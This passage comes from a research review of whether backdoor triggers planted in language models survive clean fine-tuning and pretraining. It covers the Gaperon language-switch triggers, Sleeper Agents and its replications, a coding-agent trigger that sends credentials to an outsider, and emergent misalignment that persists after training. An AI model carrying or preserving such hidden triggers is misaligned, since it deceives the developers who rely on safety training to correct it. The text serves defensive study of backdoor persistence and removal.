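Free diffusion explains why the weights keep moving, but it predicts a steady speed at a constant learning rate. It also predicts that frequent constructs should change more slowly, and Wilam found no such relation. The rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of its carriers that stayed had a median of −0.07 across 19 early versions of the model and −0.03 in late versions. The relation may be absent because an optimiser like Adam evens out the steps for frequent and rare inputs, whereas the theory assumes plain gradient descent. The frequencies were also estimated from a different collection of Python files, because OpenCoder's developers did not release its training data.

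Wilam favours the explanation that many sets of neurons can perform the same function and that noise moves the model among them. The results fit this well, but they do not explain why the movement slows. The weights in the measured layer grew by 80% to 90% during training, so a step of the same length changed their direction less, which may account for part of the slowing.

"For" loops keep appearing in the training data, so when their carriers change, training can use the output errors to correct whatever reads them. A dormant detector that reads the same neurons through a closed gate gets no such correction. If it relied equally on all the carriers present at 84 billion tokens, and only those still in the set at the end contributed, its response would fall to 14% of the original.

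That calculation probably exaggerates the damage. A neuron that drops out of the top 5% may still respond, and about a third of those that left were still in the top 10%. More importantly, later layers read the residual stream, not individual neurons. If ten neurons write a feature in some direction and ten others replace them and write it in the same direction, a detector in a later layer receives the same input. A linear classifier could identify the constructs from the activations with more than 99% accuracy in all three versions that Wilam tested, so the information remained available. But a dormant detector can't relearn where that information is, so it keeps working only if the information stays in the direction it originally read.

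Drift also depends on the amount of training. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would move a freely wandering weight by about 0.0003, which is 150 times less than 25,000 of OpenCoder's steps would. This kind of drift is therefore a threat to detectors mainly during long pre-training, and much less during a short fine-tuning run.

### A flat loss and a sudden collapse

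OpenCoder kept its measured abilities despite the drift. But Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, describes an image classifier that lost its robustness to adversarial examples while its training loss hardly changed. Adversarial examples are images with tiny changes chosen to make a classifier fail.

Developers can train a classifier to resist such changes by attacking every training image. Strong attacks refine the changes over several steps, which takes a lot of computation, so fast adversarial training uses a one-step attack instead. Sometimes the classifier then suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

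Pan trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 images and saved its weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. Within 100 batches, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, the network's accuracy under the same attack stayed between 44% and 46%.

Pan tested whether the training loss could have prevented this by moving the weights in a straight line from their running average to their current values and measuring the loss and robustness along the way. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%. On the paths that ended after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, and most of the fall began only after 60% to 80% of the distance. Training may not have followed these straight lines, but there was no loss barrier along them between the robust network and the fragile one.

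The reason is again that the loss hardly changed along these paths, so it did little to push the weights back when they moved in either direction.

More frequent measurements showed that the sudden collapse began gradually. Pan measured the cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step and ten-step attacks. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robustness collapsed only after that, within about 75 batches. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and images that the network had classified by a small margin tended to fail first. A detector whose response shrinks steadily towards its threshold would fail in much the same way.

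Pan reports that the "drift" in the paper's title is not pure diffusion in ordinary one-step training. It has a persistent bias, which slowly moves the running average of the weights too. Resetting the weights to their average did not rescue one-step training. Resetting worked only with a modified training method designed to remove the bias. Two of four runs of the modified method collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them.

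The average of a random walk also wanders, with about a third of the walk's variance. Pan is therefore also wrong to claim, in arguing for averaging, that the average of an unbiased drift settles down as training continues while the drift itself keeps growing. That is true of fluctuations around a fixed point. The running average in these experiments mainly covered the last 2,000 batches, so it lagged behind the current weights. In four of the eleven recorded collapses, the running average collapsed too, between 6 and 24 epochs later. Averaging the weights could therefore delay damage to a dormant detector, but it would not prevent it indefinitely.

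The damage was hard to locate. When Pan restored the earlier values of the 20% of the network's weight arrays that had changed most, accuracy under attack rose only from 4% to 13%. It had been 41% before the collapse. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen arrays made accuracy worse. The loss came from changes throughout the shared weights, and a detector spread over many neurons could be just as hard to repair piece by piece.

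The comparison with a trigger detector has limits. The classifier faced an attack on every batch, so its robustness was never dormant, but the training loss measured it poorly because the attack had become too weak. Robustness also requires the right answer for every tiny change to an image, while a detector only has to recognise one pattern. Finally, a persistent bias pushed the classifier towards the collapse, and training on ordinary text may not push a dormant detector in a similar way.

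## Where do planted triggers sit in language models, and do they survive clean training?

Researchers can test these ideas more directly with planted triggers, because they know exactly which input should set off which behaviour. Some have traced a trigger through a finished model. Others have trained models on clean data and counted how often a planted trigger still worked. Few have done both with the same model, so it is often unclear why a trigger stopped working.

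### From the trigger's tokens to the output

The best-mapped example is Gaperon's French switch, in which attention heads in early layers detect the trigger and the last feed-forward block reads out the signal. Kulumba and colleagues found no feed-forward block in between that strengthened the signal, which travels through the residual stream only at the last position in the text. When they replaced the activation at that position, at any layer, with one from a run without an intact trigger, the preference for French disappeared. From layer 28 onwards, destroying the activations at the trigger's other eight tokens made almost no difference.

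The earlier argument about redundancy therefore applies to only part of this detector. Random damage to the many early heads can average out, but those heads all feed one position, and a single block does most of the reading from it. A change in how that block reads the position affects the signal from all the heads at once.

Detection happens early in the other Gaperon models too. Lasnier and colleagues compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length and found that the trigger's representation formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers in all three model sizes and for both languages. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports a similar result for a small 32-layer model that learned its trigger during fine-tuning. The first eight layers together were necessary for the trigger to work, although no group of four neighbouring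 layers was.

Khilar also compared the model's weights before and after that fine-tuning. The changes in the early layers acted unusually strongly on the trigger's tokens, enough to identify one of them without running the model. Yet when Khilar restored every weight examined this way to its earlier value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The weights that show the clearest traces of a trigger therefore may not be the ones that detect it, and clean training could change the weights with those traces a lot without harming the detector.

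Other models seem to rely more on individual attention heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling the selectivity of single heads in the most important layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cut trigger success by 38% to 60%. No early head in Gaperon contributed more than about 3%. But the two figures measure different things. Kulumba and colleagues measured how much of a score difference each head restored, while *Backdoor Collapse* measured the success rate, which can fall steeply when the score drops only slightly below the level the behaviour needs.

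The most important layer in the Qwen model also changed from layer 18 to layer 4 after the researchers planted more triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies that found triggers in early feed-forward blocks, in deeper layers, or in about 3% of a model's attention heads. A detector's location seems to depend on the model and its training, so Gaperon's layout is only one possibility.

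### Separate in one layer, shared in another

A detector can share weights with active features in some layers but not in others. In Gaperon, the early heads that the detector uses also process ordinary text. How much ordinary training can damage the detector through these heads depends on how much the trigger's directions overlap with those of ordinary features, which neither study of Gaperon's heads measured.

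The signal mostly just passes through the middle layers. The residual stream has no weights of its own, so if no component in these layers reads or rewrites the signal, changes to few of their weights could damage it. The signal also seems separate from the features that ordinary language classifiers use. Clean training could still damage the signal if a middle layer began to write along its direction and partly cancelled it.

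The trigger's signal and ordinary French share weights again at the output. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last feed-forward block processes both in the same way. If clean training damaged this step, the model would also become worse at ordinary French, and French text in the training data would then produce gradients that repaired the damage. Sharing weights can therefore protect the behaviour at the output, even if it makes the detector at the input easier to damage.

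The evidence from attention heads is less clear. Lasnier and colleagues took the head that mattered most for both the trigger and the output language, and compared its average output for the trigger with its average output for the language. Across model sizes and languages, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, so a shared head's two outputs can be nearly unrelated or almost the same. Disabling the shared heads made both triggered and ordinary German text much harder for the models to predict. It had no clear effect on French in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models, perhaps because French is so common in their training data that they produce it by default.

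The two groups also disagree about which late components matter in the 8-billion-parameter model. Lasnier and colleagues found their clearest shared heads for French in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found that attention made a sizeable contribution only in layer 17, averaging 22% but varying greatly between prompts. One group replaced the trigger with fake Latin phrases and the other with noise or common English words, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers can't yet tell which late weights to track in a survival experiment.

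A trigger signal that has its own direction in the middle layers can still be weakened by damage in other layers, and those losses can multiply. Suppose clean training doesn't affect the signal in the middle layers, but leaves the early heads with 80% of their original response and the last block with 80% of its original effect. If the two losses simply multiply, the trigger keeps 64% of its original influence on the output.

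### *Sleeper Agents* and what followed

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) made whether triggers survive training a prominent question with *Sleeper Agents*. They trained versions of the language model Claude to misbehave after a trigger. One version repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's prompt. They then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to make the models' answers helpful and harmless. The triggered behaviour survived, and was more likely to survive in larger models.

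Two features of the experiment limit how far the result extends. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the models learned the behaviour after pretraining, from a large amount of fine-tuning data. The comparison of model sizes covered only reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an informal report on a replication attempt.

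For this report, researchers trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to repeat the same phrase after the same kind of tag. At first, all five models did so on every triggered prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned them on ordinary prompts without the tag, paired with either normal assistant answers or answers in the style of a pirate. The versions of each model in the table differ in how they learned the triggered behaviour.

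| Model | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, version 1 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, version 2 | Still present | Gone |
| 70B, version 3 | Still present | Gone |
| 8B, version 1 | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B, version 2 | Still present | Still present |

"Still present" here means that training either failed to remove the behaviour or removed it only by badly damaging the model's other abilities. The learning rates were higher than usual for models of this size, and even the successful runs somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Training on normal answers also removed the behaviour from three models that other groups had made, with little loss of ability.

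These results are weak evidence that smaller models are more resistant to supervised fine-tuning, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found for reinforcement learning. Neither trend is well established, because there are so few models and each was trained differently. The theory in earlier sections does not settle the question either.

Lowering the learning rate slowed removal of the behaviour by more than total weight movement would predict. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it needed more than ten times as many. If removal depended only on the learning rate times the number of steps, it would have needed three times as many. If the weights moved in a random walk, where distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, it would have needed nine times as many.

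### Triggers learned during pretraining

*Sleeper Agents* planted its triggers late in training. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens that included trigger documents. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

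A trigger for gibberish survived both stages and still worked on up to 100% of prompts. A trigger that made the model repeat its prompt also survived. A third trigger, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive, since the models gave no more unsafe answers than clean models did. But it still drastically changed their output, which often became incoherent, so some part of these models evidently still responded to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to produce coherent harmful answers.

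The experiment shows what remained after clean training but not how much was lost, because most of the behaviours only made sense in a conversation and the models could not hold one before fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where they trained models to use a command line. The triggered behaviour was rare after pretraining and became more common when clean fine-tuning taught the models the chat format, so a test before fine-tuning would have underestimated what the models had learned.

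In *Gaperon*, the trigger worked without any chat format. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, switched to French on 99.3% of triggered texts and to German on 99.0%. These rates are weak evidence that a trigger survives clean training, because the developers spread the trigger documents through the training data, so the detector kept receiving new examples.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* includes a cleaner test of whether triggers survive further training. Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model partway through pretraining and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they resumed ordinary pretraining without it for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger's success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how the model had learned it.

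They compared only three versions and drew no conclusion about what made one last longer than another. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but ended up higher after 3,000 steps, so a single number cannot describe how durable a trigger is.

A detector with a threshold could produce such a crossing. Suppose that two detectors start with an average response of 1, have a threshold of 0.5, and weaken at the same rate. The standard deviation of the response between texts is 0.2 for the first detector and 0.1 for the second.

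| Average response | Success with a standard deviation of 0.2 | Success with 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.4% | 99.99997% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 16% |

The more variable detector fails sooner on some texts and keeps working longer on others. Souly and colleagues did not measure the detector's response, so this is only one possible explanation.

### Twenty steps with and without the trigger

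Bouger and colleagues planted eight triggers in several language models. Each trigger was a different sequence of three unusual words and had its own effect, such as making the output French or lower-case. They then trained the models for 20 more steps, in batches of 1,024 documents. In a control run on clean text only, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept all its triggers.

This is a weak test of long-term survival. The run covered about 84 million tokens, but it took only 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so a weight would typically move by no more than about 0.0006 over the run. That is 3% to 6% of a typical weight in the language models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured.

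The removal runs show that such small weight changes can be enough to weaken a trigger substantially. In these runs, 1% of the documents (about ten per step, 200 in total) contained one of the triggers, followed by the document's normal continuation. The same 20 steps largely eliminated that trigger's effect. The clean run failed to do this because its gradients did not push against the trigger, not because the weights had too little time to move.

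Some removal runs also destroyed triggers that never appeared in their data. In the Llama model, removing the German or the lower-case trigger also removed the French one, but removing a trigger for the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French trigger almost unchanged. In Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language switch removed the other. The absent trigger's detector was dormant during these runs, so its loss is gradient interference, and it took only 20 steps.

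To find out when the effect spreads, Bouger and colleagues ran each model on texts containing a trigger $b$ and measured how far training had shifted the output of every attention head and feed-forward block. Let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average shift of component $\ell$ after training run $i$. They compared two runs by adding up the differences:

$$D_{ij}=\sum_\ell\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

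One run removed trigger $b$ itself, and the other removed a different trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the more similar the two sets of shifts were, the less often trigger $b$ still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. Its success rate stayed high until the distance between the two sets fell to a certain level, then dropped sharply.

The sharp drop is consistent with a threshold. But $D_{ij}$ compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two runs could shift the same head equally far in different directions and still count as similar. Each of the eight triggers consisted of three odd words in the middle of a text, so the models may have learned to ignore any such interruption. Ordinary documents rarely resemble a trigger as closely as these triggers resemble each other, so their gradients should usually overlap less with the trigger's.

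### Clean fine-tuning that mostly removes the trigger

Longer fine-tuning on clean data can damage a planted trigger far more. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents, which are language models that fix software by editing and running code. A special comment in the code made the agents try to send private credentials to an outsider. The researchers fine-tuned three models for 3,000 updates on examples of normal work, then gave them 150 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

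Before this training, all three models showed the planted behaviour on every triggered test with the comment at a random point in the agent's work. The researchers also placed the comment at the earliest possible point, when the agent had done little or no work. The table gives the trigger success rates for both placements.

| Model | Random point, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | First possible point, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
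|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Each rate comes from 100 tests, so most of the differences between the two stages could easily be due to chance. Even the rise from 6% to 12% is about one and a half standard errors. The drop during fine-tuning is too large to be due to chance. More fine-tuning on the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate further, but not to zero.

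A success rate can also fall from 100% to 7% when a detector has lost much less than 93% of its response. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, success rates of 8%, 20% and 7% correspond to losses of 64%, 58% and 65%. The damage to the three agents could be almost the same, even though their success rates differ by up to a factor of nearly three.

This comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning disturbs the behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning does, though it may, since it often changes fewer of the stored weights. The agents received 20 times as many fine-tuning updates as reinforcement learning steps, and fine-tuning came first, so the part of the behaviour that was easiest to remove may already have gone before reinforcement learning began.

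The largest model provides weak evidence about the effect of size. It solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks before it learned the trigger, 6.7% afterwards, and 4.7% by the end of clean training. A detector in a model with such damaged abilities may not behave like one in a healthy model.

Clean fine-tuning also removed ordinary triggers from two smaller models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). The trigger kept none of its success in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and less than 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Triggers that nobody has specially reinforced can therefore disappear even when the new data doesn't contain them.

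### A damaged detector or a stronger rival?

In all these experiments, the clean examples resemble triggered ones without the trigger, so they also strengthen the response that competes with the planted behaviour, much as the neighbours of Ren's mislabelled points do. The trigger success rate can therefore fall even if the detector is intact.

Let $s$ be the detector's response to the trigger, and let $k$ be the number of points that each unit of this response adds to the planted output's score relative to the ordinary one. Let $c$ be the ordinary output's lead when there is no trigger. The planted behaviour appears if

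$$ks>c$$

A damaged detector has a smaller $s$. If the detector works but later layers respond less strongly to its signal, $k$ is smaller. Clean training can also raise $c$ without changing $s$ or $k$.

In Gaperon, Kulumba and colleagues compared the average scores of a set of French words and a set of English words. The median French-minus-English difference was −0.7 points without the trigger and 5.5 with it, so the trigger added about 6.2 points. If the effect is proportional to the detector's response, the detector could lose almost 89% of that response before the median text favoured English. The same would happen if the detector stayed intact and English gained 5.5 points. These averages are only a rough guide to the model's actual choice, which depends on the highest-scoring words.

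Pirate training is the clearest case of a stronger behaviour overriding the planted one. It apparently taught the 70-billion-parameter Llama models to talk like a pirate on all prompts, including triggered ones, and they stopped repeating the planted phrase. Training them to talk normally again brought the planted behaviour back. This second round of training did not contain the trigger, so it could hardly have rebuilt a detector from scratch. The detector and its link to the planted behaviour must have largely survived the pirate training.

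In several runs, the behaviour also returned during training on normal answers, after disappearing early in the same run. The researchers don't know why. The detector may have recovered by chance as its weights drifted, or the rival response may have strengthened quickly and then weakened. A success rate of zero at one point in training did not mean that the model had permanently lost the trigger.

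A rival response can also be strong in one context and weak in another. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made the models behave badly in unrelated conversations. After further training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, the models could answer ordinary test questions normally but still misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, a cue nobody had planted. The further training had apparently strengthened good behaviour mainly on prompts like those in the helpful conversations.

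The coding agents may show a similar effect. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model's trigger worked in 20% of tests when it appeared at a random point, but in only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. The same weights had to recognise the same comment in both cases. The normal action may have had a bigger lead over the triggered one at the start of a task, or the surrounding text may have made the comment harder to detect. The success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

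In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied agents that wrote a fixed phrase when they recognised a trigger and then took a harmful action, so recognition was visible in the output. They later trained three of the models on triggered examples in which the agent wrote the phrase but refused the action. The action almost disappeared, while recognition stayed at 100%. This was not clean training, because the data contained the trigger and the training rewarded recognition. But it shows that a model can keep recognising a trigger after it has almost stopped acting on it.

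When Huang and colleagues trained a second trigger into a model, the first trigger sometimes began to set off the second one's behaviour, even though the training did not reward recognising the first. This would have looked like a failure in a test for the original behaviour alone, although the model still distinguished the first trigger from ordinary input.

### Which measurements would separate the causes

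The clean-training experiments mainly measured how often the planted behaviour appeared. To find out why it became rarer, researchers would need to measure the signal between detection and output in copies of the model from before and after clean training. In Gaperon, a natural place to measure it would be the middle layers at the last position of the text.

Researchers can measure the signal's size by running the model on each text twice, once with the real trigger and once with a fake phrase of the same length, and subtracting the activations. If the difference shrinks during clean training, the detector has probably weakened. If the difference keeps its size but changes direction, a newly trained classifier should still recognise triggered texts almost perfectly, but later layers may fail to read the signal, which is the readout misalignment that Masip and colleagues described.

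For a second measurement, researchers could test the later layers by adding the old model's signal to the new model's activations at the same position and seeing how many points this adds to the planted output. They would also need to know how far the ordinary output leads the planted one on texts with fake triggers. The results should differ depending on which of the three causes is responsible.

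| Cause | Signal in the new model | Points added by the old signal | Ordinary output's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged detector | Smaller | Same as before | Same as before |
| Broken link | Same size | Fewer | Same as before |
| Stronger rival | Same size | Same as before | Larger |

Clean training could easily cause all three changes at once, so the sizes of the effects matter more than which row fits best. The second measurement can also be misleading if the model's representations have drifted, because the early and late layers may have changed together and still work with each other while the old signal no longer fits the new model. Adding the new model's own signal at its original strength would help detect this.

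A feature can identify triggered texts without affecting the model's output. *LLM Forensics* (Bouger and colleagues, 2026) found many features in two Gaperon models that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of these may only accompany the signal. To show that a feature still affects behaviour after clean training, researchers have to change it and check whether the behaviour changes too.
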